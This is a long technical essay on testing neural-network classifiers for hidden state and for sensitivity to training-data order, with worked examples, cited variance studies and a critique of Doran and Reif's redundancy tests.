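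Hardware faults can create unintended state. A flipped bit in a stored weight, for example, lasts until the program reloads the weight. On a configurable chip, a stray particle may instead alter the memory that defines the circuit. The repeated-input test catches such a fault only if it occurs during the test and changes the output for the chosen image. Software bugs can also create unintended state. For example, if a program copies each image into a larger buffer but clears the border only at start-up, one oversized image would leave stray pixels around all the later ones.

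The memory may also be outside the network. In Hydari and Iqbal's model of an AI agent, the state includes the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the available tools, and outside conditions such as files and the time of day. To repeat a decision, engineers have to restore all of these as well as the prompt. A camera system that reports the most common label from the last five frames has a simpler kind of outside memory. It passes the repeated-input test because five identical labels always give the same result, but if a single 4 follows five 7s, it reports "7".

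### Stronger tests for memory

The improvement that takes the least work is to mix the images. Testers first record each image's output from a fresh start. They then run the whole test set in a random order without restarting and compare each output with the recorded one. After a restart, they repeat the comparison with the order reversed. Each image in any pair comes first in one of the two runs, so if one image sets a permanent flag that affects the other, a mismatch will appear in one of the runs.

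Memory that lasts for only one image is harder to find. If the effect occurs only between two specific images, a random order of 10,000 images has a 1 in 10,000 chance of placing the second directly after the first. Effects that involve whole classes are much easier to catch. The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so a 7 directly follows a 4 about 100 times in one random order, and an effect of every 4 on a 7 that follows it would occur each time.

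To catch the rarer effects, testers can use the nine-hour sequence that shows every image directly after every other one. For a classifier that should have only one state, this is what Chow calls a "switch cover". He warns that such a cover can still miss errors, and he found a subtle one in the process-control module that an arbitrary switch cover could not detect. In a classifier, the sequence could also miss an effect that appears only after two particular images in a row.

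Testers also have to decide how often to reset the classifier. If they never do, a flag set by the first image could affect all the later outputs, and those outputs would still agree with one another. If they reset it too often, a counter never gets far enough to have an effect. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* argues that few resets are often desirable and gives a method for joining the required test sequences with as few resets as possible. For a classifier, it makes sense to test outputs from fresh starts and also do some very long runs.

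Testers can check a classifier for hidden state by running two copies of it. One copy processes a realistic stream of images for hours or days. At intervals, the testers restart the other copy, give both the same image, and compare the outputs. They need to know what a restart clears, because adapted weights or settings saved to disk will survive it. They should also fix the choice of algorithms beforehand, so that timing at start-up can't lead the two copies to use different ones.

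Testers who can read the program's memory can check its state as well as its outputs. Before and after each image, they hash everything that could influence a later output, including the weights in working memory, the running averages, the generator's state and any caches. If the two hashes match for image x, then d(s₀, x) = s₀, so the classifier is back in its initial state.

This check is far more powerful than comparing outputs, because if every image in a set leaves the initial state unchanged, so does any sequence of those images, however long. 10,000 checks, one per image, cover every sequence in the table above, including those that would take 10¹⁰¹⁵ years to run. The late counter would fail the check on the first image, and each flag would fail on the first image that sets it.

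It is hard to make sure that the hash covers everything relevant. Testers may be unable to read some of a GPU's memory or some of the registers on a chip. Other memory, such as a log or a frame counter, is bound to change, and testers have to show that no output depends on it. Activations need the same care because they often stay in working memory after the network has finished with an image. They are harmless if the program overwrites each value before reading it, but if it reads an old value by mistake, activations from one image affect how the next is processed. Testers can check for this by filling the working memory with random values between images and confirming that the outputs don't change.

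Even a complete hash covers only the images that the testers presented. For other images, they have to inspect the code or the circuit. Reviewers list every part of memory that persists between images, work out what can change it, and check whether any output depends on it. They can sometimes avoid this analysis by making the memory impossible to change, for instance by marking the weights read-only so that any attempt to alter them stops the program. The list is fairly short for a small fixed circuit, but for a program on a GPU it also has to cover libraries and drivers whose source code the reviewers may not have.

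Qin and colleagues show that inspection can work even for a program with a great deal of memory. They prove that every value in Vosti's cache equals the one the program would get by starting again with an empty cache, and that each step keeps this true. The cache can therefore affect how quickly an output arrives but not the output itself. They still ran thousands of bitwise comparisons, but note that passing such tests doesn't establish determinism beyond the cases tested.

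### What Doran and Reif's wording allows

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif write that the test helps to show that internal states do "not necessarily affect the output". This means that any states that exist leave the output unchanged in at least one situation, and the test provides one. Shortening the claim to "internal states do not affect the output" would be wrong, because all three machines in the table are consistent with the original wording and none is consistent with the shorter version.

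In a safety argument, this test alone could support the claim that one particular image gave equal scores in 10,000 consecutive presentations on the hardware used. It could also support the claim that the scores would stay the same under further repetition if the system's only memory is a counter of 13 bits or fewer. It could not support any claim about an image that follows a different one.

Later in the paper, Doran and Reif describe neural network classifiers as "generally stateless" to introduce temporal redundancy, not as a result of the test. The description is true of LFC and CNV as mathematical functions, because neither network feeds anything back from one image to the next. Whether it is true of a finished product depends on the software and hardware around the network. For their own system, the better argument for statelessness starts from the circuit's design, which has fixed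 thresholds and doesn't update its weights during inference. Testers could then mix the image order and hash the memory to check that the circuit and its software match the design.

Evidence about hidden state matters for two-out-of-two voting because the voter can't provide it. Two identical channels that start together and receive the same images in the same order go through the same states. If a 4 sets a flag that causes the next 7 to be mislabeled, both channels make the same error and the voter accepts the result. The channels disagree only if their histories differ, for example because only one has restarted. Engineers would then probably look for a hardware fault, although both channels were working as programmed.

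## How to run the shuffled-training-order test

Two training runs usually produce different networks even when the file order stays the same. In *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, twice with the same code, data and GPU. One network got 99.16% of the test images right and the other 98.64%, and they gave different labels to 48 of 2,500 images. If the researchers had reordered the files before the second run, they could easily have attributed all 48 differences to the new order.

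The shuffled-order test needs a control because factors other than the data order can also change the final weights. The testers first train the network twice with the data in the same order and check that the final weights are bitwise identical. If they are, the testers can change only the order, and any difference in the weights must come from that change.

### How to get an exact replay

A training program makes random choices when it sets the starting weights, orders the data, applies dropout, and flips or crops images to add variety (data augmentation). Each of these needs its own seed, because changing a single shared seed to reorder the data would also change the starting weights.

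Chen and colleagues kept the random choices the same between runs without setting seeds, because engineers they interviewed at Huawei worried that a badly chosen seed would hurt accuracy. On Linux, programs get their randomness from bytes that the operating system supplies. The researchers' tool saved those bytes during the first run and supplied them again during the second. The saved file was 13 kilobytes for each image classifier. This method needs no change to the training code, but it is less convenient for the shuffled-order test, because testers would have to find the bytes that determine the order and replace only those.

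The arithmetic also has to give the same results in each run. Training includes a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each weight changed, and this pass often adds numbers in an order that varies between runs. In LeNet-5, the variation came from one function, which adds the constant b to each neuron's sum. After Chen and colleagues replaced it with a repeatable version, the two runs matched in every label and in the training error after every epoch (one pass through the data).

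The method also worked for five other image classifiers and, after an experimental patch to another function, for a commercial model that forecasts energy use. Training the image classifiers took 24% to 114% longer, mainly because of the repeatable functions. Warden's *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* mentions a larger slowdown, in which a run went from 28 minutes to 105.

Chen and colleagues' criteria don't include the weights, though identical errors in every epoch make identical weights likely. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, a study from the German Federal Office for Information Security, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) compared the weights directly. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs. They set seeds for Python, two libraries, the augmentation and the dropout, and switched on TensorFlow's repeatable operations.

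Every run on the same machine then gave the same weights, but runs on different machines gave completely different weights. The network reached 84.9% accuracy on a machine with a GPU and 83.6% on one without. The first network labeled a photograph of a chow-chow "dog" with 88% confidence, and the second labeled it "cat" with 76%. All the runs in a shuffled-order test should therefore use the same machine, or machines that the control has shown to match.

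Their second network, a small version of Xception, gave repeatable results on CPUs. To make it repeatable on a GPU, they had to replace one type of layer and remove the skip connections, which left a network with little in common with the original. A team in this position would do better to run the test on a CPU than to test a network it doesn't intend to use. In their experiments, CPU training took about 52 seconds per epoch, compared with 18 for non-repeatable training on a GPU.

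PyTorch now has a general setting for repeatable operations. According to Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the setting stops the program with an error if an operation has no repeatable version, and it guarantees repeatability only within one release on one platform. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that a language model's outputs matched bit for bit across reruns at only 30% of positions in the text, and that the setting didn't fix this. The cause was a single attention routine, and the reruns matched at every position once it was disabled.

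That experiment involved inference, but the same could happen in training, so testers should rely on hashes rather than settings. They can hash the weights at the start, after the first batch and after each epoch. The hash should also cover any running averages the training program keeps with the weights. If the final weights differ, the first mismatched hash shows when the two runs diverged.

A single successful replay is weak evidence, so testers should repeat the control in fresh sessions at the beginning, middle and end of the series.

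### Exact replay in recent training systems

By 2026, developers were reporting exact replay for far larger networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its language model of that name, describes "end-to-end, bitwise batch-invariant, and deterministic kernels" for both training and inference, with minimal loss of speed. In the backward pass of attention, each of the GPU's processing units adds into its own buffer, and a later step combines the buffers in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which unit finishes first. These are DeepSeek's own claims. Yang and colleagues describe the system in the same terms, but they are summarizing DeepSeek's report, not confirming it independently.

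*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), a smaller project, describes medical classifiers whose trained weights had matching hashes across separate runs on one type of GPU. For one network, the researchers rewrote the only backward-pass routine that used atomic adds. This slowed training by about 1%, whereas they put the slowdown from PyTorch's general determinism setting at 20% to 30%.

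Replay across different makes of chip is harder because they round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solves this for training with 4-bit numbers. The products of such numbers have so few digits that an ordinary 32-bit total often holds their sum exactly, and an exact sum is the same in any order on any chip. In their measurements, at least 99.2% of the sums in matrix multiplications met this condition. Their program checks for it with little computation and uses a slower exact method for the other sums. In runs of 200 steps, the complete training state of a language model matched bit for bit between AMD and Nvidia chips.

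They also compare earlier systems, including Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models, and OPEN-1B, the language model built for outside checking.

| System | Where training runs match | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Same machine and software | 24–114% more time |
| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* | Same hardware | About 1% for one network |
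| Megatron Core, as reported by Rhyner and colleagues | Same division of the work among GPUs | 2% |
| CertiSum | AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and different divisions of the work | 11.8–60.5% at larger input sizes |
| OPEN-1B, by Donaghy and colleagues | CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times the time |

A classifier that trains on one GPU needs only same-machine replay, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip the control.

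### Changing only the order

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, set out a protocol that suits the shuffled-order test:

1. List every source of randomness in training and give each its own seed.
2. If a source has no seed, as with racing sums on a GPU, switch it off. In their experiments this slowed the affected operations by about 15%.
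3. Keep every seed constant except the one for the data order.
4. Train R networks, each with a different order seed.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of their accuracy, and compare the networks in pairs.

The study trained 100 image classifiers, varying only the order of the training data, then did the same for the starting weights, the data augmentation, the order of parallel additions and several combinations of these, for a total of 700 networks. Testing each source of variation separately lets a team judge whether data order matters more or less than, for example, the starting weights.

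A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is itself uncertain. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from R runs has a relative error of √(2/(R − 1)). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and taking a square root halves a small relative error:

relative error of the standard deviation ≈ 1/√(2(R − 1))

The formula gives about 70% for two runs, 24% for 10 and 7% for 100, so an estimate from two runs is almost useless. Summers and Dinneen report a standard deviation for data order of 0.25 ± 0.02 percentage points, which fits the formula.

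Halving the error takes about four times as many runs, which is quick for a small network but slow for a large one. In Chen and colleagues' repeatable set-up, LeNet-5 trained in 1.7 minutes, so 100 runs would take less than three hours. Their largest image classifier took 15 hours, so 10 runs would take about six days on one GPU, and 100 runs about two months.

The protocol measures the effect of order for one set of starting weights, and another set might be more sensitive. A team with time to spare can repeat a shorter series with new starting weights.

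If exact replay is impossible, the team can train one group of networks with the training data in the same order and another with it in different orders, then compare how much the networks vary within each group. This takes twice as many runs, and it can reveal an effect of data order only if that effect stands out from the other variation.

### Traps in the data loader

The data loader is the part of the training program that reads the examples and groups them into batches. Some loaders sort the files by name. If the testers shuffle the files on disk, such a loader restores the original order, so the "shuffled" run is just another replay and the test passes without having tested a new order. A sorting loader would produce a result like Doran and Reif's, in which reordering had no effect on the output.

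Testers can check that shuffling changed the training order by logging each image's number as it enters training and hashing the list for every epoch. The hashes should match in the control and differ after shuffling. If they differ but the final weights are bitwise identical, testers should look for a mistake, such as comparing a file with itself.

Other loaders reshuffle the data before every epoch, so rearranging the files works like changing the order seed. If the seed makes the loader take the fifth file, then the second, then the ninth, those positions hold different images after the rearrangement, and the network trains on another random order. This is a fair test of random orders, but to test a particular order, such as all the images from one camera followed by all the images from another, the testers have to turn off the reshuffling.

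A shuffled training order can be replayed exactly if a seed controls the shuffling. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the networks trained on 200,000 examples five times, in a different order each time. One "shuffle seed" determined the full sequence of one million examples, so two networks with the same seed received the same sequence.

The number of parallel workers can also affect the order. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary loader may repeat its order reliably with eight workers but give a different order with four. They avoid this by defining a single sequence from the seed and the list of data, then assigning its items to the workers in turn. With eight workers, the first gets items 0, 8, 16 and so on.

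A new order usually changes which examples share a batch as well. The training program averages the weight changes that the examples in a batch call for, so new groupings give new averages. Testers can separate these effects by shuffling in different ways:

| What the testers shuffle | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batches | The examples in each batch | An effect of sequence alone |
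| Examples within each batch | The sequence and contents of the batches | Rounding, since exact averages wouldn't change |
| All the examples | Neither | The combined effect |

Augmentation can spoil even this comparison. Many programs draw random numbers as the images arrive, so an image moved from first place to five-hundredth gets a different crop even with a fixed seed. Donaghy and colleagues compute each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so that different machines get the same numbers. Testers can replace the position with the image's number and the epoch, so that each image gets the same crop in a given epoch wherever it appears.

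Shuffling can also change which images the network trains on. With a batch size of 128, MNIST's 60,000 training images fill 468 batches and leave 96 images over. If the loader shuffles once and drops the incomplete batch, the network never trains on those 96, and a new order leaves out a different 96. The same problem arises if a script shuffles the data and then sets aside the last part to monitor progress. Testers should set that part aside before they shuffle.

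The length of training may vary too. The commercial model in Chen and colleagues' study stopped training once its error had not improved for five epochs. Testers should either fix the number of epochs or report it with the results.

### What to compare

In the control, testers should compare the weights and accept only a bitwise match. After shuffling, the weights are much less informative, because two neurons in a layer can swap places along with all their connections, which changes the stored weights but not the function the network computes. Testers should therefore judge the retrained networks by their outputs.

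| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Correlation, or largest difference, over all test images | Whether the labels changed |
| Disagreement rate | Share of test images with different labels | Whether the changes made the labels better or worse |
| Accuracy | Standard deviation and lowest value over all runs | Errors that moved from one image to another |
| Errors on safety-relevant classes | Number of errors per class in each run | Small effects, if the class has few images |

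Summers and Dinneen also average the outputs of two networks. If the networks were the same, the average would be no more accurate than either one, so an improvement is a sign that they differ.

Errors by class are worth checking separately because accuracy on one class can change far more than overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues repeatedly trained one 100-class network using fixed seeds but not the repeatable operations. Within each pair of runs, overall accuracy differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, while accuracy on a single class differed by as much as 25 points.

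For example, a team trains the machine-parts classifier in two different orders and tests both networks on the same 10,000 images:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 9,932 |
| Only the first right | 26 |
| Only the second right | 28 |
| Both wrong, with different labels | 2 |
| Both wrong, with the same label | 12 |

The first network is right on 9,958 images and the second on 9,960, so their accuracies differ by only 0.02 percentage points. But they disagree on 56 images (0.56%). The new order corrects 28 of the first network's 42 errors and introduces 26 new ones.

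Suppose one of the ten classes is "cracked" and has 1,000 test images. The first network misses 4 cracked parts and the second misses 11, even though the second is slightly more accurate overall. If exactly one of those parts was missed by both networks, the first alone missed 3 and the second alone missed 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The team has good reason to train more networks, but it can't yet conclude that the second order is worse.

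### Setting acceptance limits

As with the repeated-input test, the team should write down its limits in advance. For the parts classifier, they might be:

- In every control run, the final weights must be bitwise identical to the original's.
- Every retrained network must make at most 60 errors overall and miss at most 8 cracked parts.
- No two networks may disagree on more than 100 of the 10,000 images.

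The second network fails under these limits because it misses 11 cracked parts, even though it has the higher accuracy. The limits apply to each network separately, because an average could be within them even if one network is not.

The limits on errors should come from the safety requirements of the whole system, while the limit on disagreement depends on how the team will use the networks. A team that plans to retrain the network regularly and reuse some of the old test evidence needs a low disagreement rate. Disagreement with other possible networks matters less if the team will train the network once, freeze it and test that exact copy. If two separately trained networks vote, the limit also caps how often the system may be undecided.

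The formula for clean results in the repeated-input test also applies here, so if ten random orders all pass, up to 26% of orders could still fail. The team can't count the 45 pairs among ten networks as independent trials because each network appears in nine pairs.

### Checking the data order from outside

A team could train in dozens of orders and report only those that passed, or declare an order it never used. For a small classifier, an outside checker can repeat the declared run on the same type of machine and compare the final hashes. Repeating the run is too expensive for a large network.

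Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper check:

1. The trainer hashes every training example, adds a random number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. Public formulas turn this seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example would change the whole order, so the trainer can't tailor the examples to their place in the sequence.
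3. During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints. It later gives these to the checker with the data and the code.
4. The checker recomputes the order and tests whether the checkpoints fit it.

The test relies on a network doing unusually well on examples it has just trained on. Between two checkpoints, the network should therefore improve unusually much on the examples that the trainer says it used in that interval. With 1% of the examples, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training. The checker can also retrain suspicious segments and compare the weights within a tolerance, so the method doesn't require exact replay.

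The method can confirm that an example belongs to a segment, but not its exact place there. It can also miss a small number of added examples, such as those that create a backdoor. Choi and colleagues tested it only on language models, and they warn that image models, which often train on the same data many times, may need a different version. The trainer can still try several random numbers and report the best run, unless required to publish the number in advance.

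*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical method of training one model in the recorded order and several on independent reshuffles, then measuring how far the first stands out from the rest on a given text. This could link a text to a particular training order, but it requires several extra training runs.

A stricter check is to replay training steps exactly. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash for each of OPEN-1B's training steps, so an outsider can replay a step on their own hardware and compare the result bit for bit. The seed and the list of data determine which examples belong to that step, and training on different examples would almost certainly change the hash. Nobody could replay all 80,957 steps on one machine, so many people have to share the work. The method depends on RepOps, a library described in *Verde* (2025) that fixes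 the order of arithmetic across different hardware.

The checker also has to rule out examples that the trainer didn't declare. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that statistical checks can usually show only that certain data were used. It presents a method meant to also prove that certain data were not used.

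## What happens to a network when its training data are reordered

Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so swapping two consecutive examples changes the weights after both steps. Simple algebra gives the size of the difference for one swap. The difference has usually grown far larger by the end of training, so Doran and Reif's report that the order had no effect is hard to accept.

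### Two steps in two orders

Suppose the program trains on one example at a time. For each example, it calculates the gradient g, which is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and moves the weights by −hg, where h is the step size. The curvature H measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. With many weights, H is a square table of numbers called the Hessian matrix.

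From starting weights w, a step on example A leads to w − h g_A. The next step uses B's gradient at this new point. The weights have moved by −h g_A, so B's gradient has changed from g_B to roughly g_B − h H_B g_A. After both steps, the weights are:

A then B: w − h(g_A + g_B) + h² H_B g_A

Exchanging the letters gives the result for the other order:

B then A: w − h(g_A + g_B) + h² H_A g_B

Only the last terms differ. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

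difference = h²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

This leaves out terms in h³ and higher powers, which are much smaller when h is small.

For example, take a model with a single weight that starts at 0. Its output is the weight times the input, and both examples have an input of 1. The target is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the error is ½(w − target)², the gradient is w − target and the curvature is 1. With h = 0.5, the weight moves as follows:

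| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B then A | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula gives 0.25 × (1 × (−1) − 1 × 0) = −0.25. Because the curvature is constant here, this is exactly the difference between 0.25 and 0.5. The last example has more influence, so the weight ends nearer to 0 when B is last and nearer to 1 when A is last.

The order doesn't matter if the program averages the two gradients and takes one step. The average gradient at 0 is −0.5, so the weight moves to 0.25 whichever example comes first. Likewise, training doesn't depend on order if every step uses the whole training set, except that the computer may round the sum differently when it adds the gradients in a new order.

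Order also loses its effect in some convex problems, where the error surface is a bowl with one lowest point. The combined error for A and B is lowest at w = 0.5. If the program goes through the two examples many times while gradually reducing h to zero, the weight ends at 0.5 in either order. If h stays at 0.5, the weight after each pass settles at 1/3 when B comes last and at 2/3 when A comes last. A smaller fixed h reduces this gap but does not eliminate it. With h fixed at 0.01, the weight settles at about 0.4975 when B comes last and 0.5025 when A comes last.

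A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, has a convex error surface under the usual measures of error. The error surface of a network with hidden layers generally has many low points, and a small difference early in training can determine which one the network reaches.

### One hundred orders

Summers and Dinneen measured how large these differences become by varying one source of randomness and fixing the rest. They trained a 14-layer network for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They reshuffled the training images between epochs, and the network labelled about 90% of the test images correctly. Each row of the table describes 100 networks.

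| What differed between the networks | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement rate | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Order of parallel additions | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
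| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Two networks that differed only in the order of their training data gave different labels to about 1,060 of the 10,000 test images. Their accuracies were nearly the same, with each network getting about 1,000 images wrong.

For the last and most surprising row of the table, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training both networks had about 90% accuracy, but the two classifiers differed as much as if every starting weight had been changed.

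The rows are so similar because training magnifies any difference in the weights until it reaches roughly the same size, so a rounding error has about as much effect as a complete reshuffle of the training data. Even when the runs were identical for the first 50 epochs and varied only after that, the spread in accuracy was nearly as large.

Smaller steps don't reduce the disagreement caused by reordering. When Summers and Dinneen cut the maximum step size from 0.40 to 0.10 and varied only the data order, the disagreement rate rose from 10.6% to 11.6%, even though, by the formula for a single swap, cutting the step size h to a quarter should cut the effect of one swap to a sixteenth.

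When only one bit changed, linear models produced identical test labels, as the theory predicts. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the disagreement rate to 23.4%. When all the sources of randomness varied, two linear models disagreed on 5.5% of images even though their training problem is convex, perhaps because random crops and flips gave each run slightly different training data.

The weights can differ even when the order of the training data stays the same. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained their publication classifier 1,000 times, for ten epochs each, using nondeterministic operations and got 1,000 different sets of weights.

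On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are much easier to classify than photographs, a simple network reached 99.14% accuracy. The disagreement rate was 0.56% when every source varied and 0.30% when only one bit of the weights changed. Summers and Dinneen give no separate figure for data order, but they argue that any change to the weights should produce at least as much variation as a one-bit change. The rate for data order therefore probably lies between the two, at about 30 to 56 images in 10,000.

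### How much of the spread is luck

If one order gives 94.6% accuracy and another gives 94.2%, the first network is not necessarily better. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, with new starting weights, data order and augmentation in every run. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

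He then split the test set in half. The runs that ranked in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck with particular images.

Jordan explains the luck by treating each test image as a biased coin that every training run tosses again. One image got the right label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the tosses are independent, both should be right in 21.97% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.83%. When the errors on n images are independent, the variance of the accuracy is:

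variance = [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)] / n²

Here ε is the share of runs that get an image wrong. For the 64-epoch networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Because variances add, real differences in quality between the networks can account only for the remaining variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate, from unrounded data, is 0.033.

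Nearly all the runs would therefore have the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. A team that trains on ten orderings of the data and keeps the network with the best test result gains almost nothing. A run that misses a minimum accuracy by a few images may also be no worse than one that meets it. The networks still make different mistakes.

Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Nobody knows why. This exception is important for safety because it suggests that retrained networks can differ more in service than in testing if the images in service are unlike the training images.

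Earlier studies had disagreed about how important data order is. Jordan summarizes four of them:

- Fort and colleagues (2019) found that order changed fewer labels than the starting weights did, when the step size was below its best value.
- Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the order had no effect on how many labels changed, whereas fixing the starting weights reduced the number.
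- Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that order mattered more than the starting weights.
- Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between the two.

Jordan repeated the comparison with separate seeds and 4,000 runs per setting. After one epoch, varying a single source produced 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three together. After 64 epochs, varying any one source produced as much variance as varying all three. Differences in training length could explain some of the conflict, and the step size may explain more of it, but no one has rerun the four studies under common conditions.

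He also found that changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect to multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the weight change produced a disagreement rate of 5.14%, compared with 5.19% for completely new seeds. A team testing whether order matters may therefore need to move only a few images.

### Certified robustness varies more than accuracy

Retrained networks with similar accuracy can still differ in other ways, such as their certified robustness. An engineer measures this with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's label for an image can't change as long as no pixel changes by more than a set limit, ε. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

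Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this share varies between training runs. They trained ten small networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their training seed. They ran a leading verifier on 100 test images for each network, allowing up to five minutes per proof. They also split the 100 images into halves to see whether a network that did well on one half did well on the other.

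| Images | Pixel limit ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Correlation between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The ten MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness varied up to 500 times as much, and at worst differed by 83 percentage points between two networks.

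That ratio somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set test accuracy, which makes the accuracies more similar and can make some runs longer than others. The verifier can also run out of time on an image whose label is stable, so part of the spread may reflect differences in how easy the networks are to analyse. Even so, a standard deviation of 28.9 points is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

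The study varied the whole seed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data order. Every source of randomness has about the same effect on accuracy and disagreement in long training runs, so changing the order alone would probably change certified robustness. Checking that prediction would require training the networks.

The correlations show that on MNIST, the same networks did well on both halves, so some seeds produced networks that were easier to certify. Luck with particular images explains most of the variation in accuracy, but it can't explain these results. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so a network that did well on one set of images might be unremarkable on the next.

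For certification, the main consequence is that a proof of robustness applies to only one set of weights. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of certification methods, makes the same point about trained models and adds that a network that fails may need expensive retraining. Engineers have to run the verifier again after any retraining, even when the data differ only in order and the new network's accuracy matches the old one's. EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, and an applicant who submits only accuracy figures could miss a very large difference between networks.

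Le and Cao argue that engineers shouldn't train many networks and pick the one with the highest certified robustness, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test images. They are right about claims for other images, but the proofs remain valid for the chosen network and the images that the verifier checked. A sensible compromise is to choose the network using one set of images and report its certified robustness on a fresh set.

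Le and Cao also compared their results with 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness by 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers reported how much the result varied between training runs, and all the improvements were smaller than the largest standard deviation in Le and Cao's results on either set of images. However, Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained specially for robustness may vary less.

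A proof can also fail to carry over to the program that runs the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that engineers can verify a floating-point network only if they know the order of all its operations. It also lists batch order among the common reasons training gives different results, and cites a case in which repeating a training run on another platform changed the accuracy by 2.9%. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues in which floating-point effects made 3% of the verifiers' verdicts wrong. The proof therefore depends on both the weights and the arithmetic, and engineers have to record both.

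### Doran and Reif's result

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif reported that the order of the training data did not affect the output, as they had expected. The training images were in a single file, and the training program worked through them epoch by epoch. The paper gives few details of the test and doesn't specify the seed or shuffling settings, so any explanation of the result is partly conjecture.

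The retrained networks were very probably not bitwise identical. Reordering the training data changes the weights from the first step where the order differs, and further training usually magnifies the change.

The best counterargument is that Doran and Reif's networks were binary. Each trained one-bit weight records only the sign of the underlying floating-point weight, so changes that don't cross zero don't affect it. Binary networks might therefore be less sensitive to training order than the networks in the other studies, none of which were binary. But LFC has about 2.9 million weights and constants, and networks trained in different orders could match exactly only if every weight ended with the same sign. A weight that changes sign switches between −1 and +1, a far larger change than the one-bit changes that altered hundreds of labels on CIFAR-10.

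It is also unlikely that every test label stayed the same. If each of 10,000 images independently had a 0.30% chance of changing its label, which is the lower of the MNIST disagreement rates, the chance that none would change is about one in 11 trillion. That rate comes from a different network, but Doran and Reif's own pairs of CNV networks disagreed on 30 to 46 of the test images. The networks in each pair also differed in their number of bits, however.

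If Doran and Reif compared labels on a small sample, they could easily have seen no change. With a disagreement rate between 0.30% and 0.56%, 100 images have a 57% to 74% chance of all keeping their labels.

They most likely compared accuracy. They had reported the percentage of correct classifications for the other experiments, so they would already have had this figure. On MNIST, Summers and Dinneen measured a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.046 percentage points with all sources varying. The accuracies of two such networks typically differ by about five images in 10,000, enough to move CNV W1A1 from 99.58% to 99.53%. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, there is about a 30% chance that two runs score within two images of each other. Anyone who expected no effect and retrained only once or twice could reasonably have concluded that there was none.

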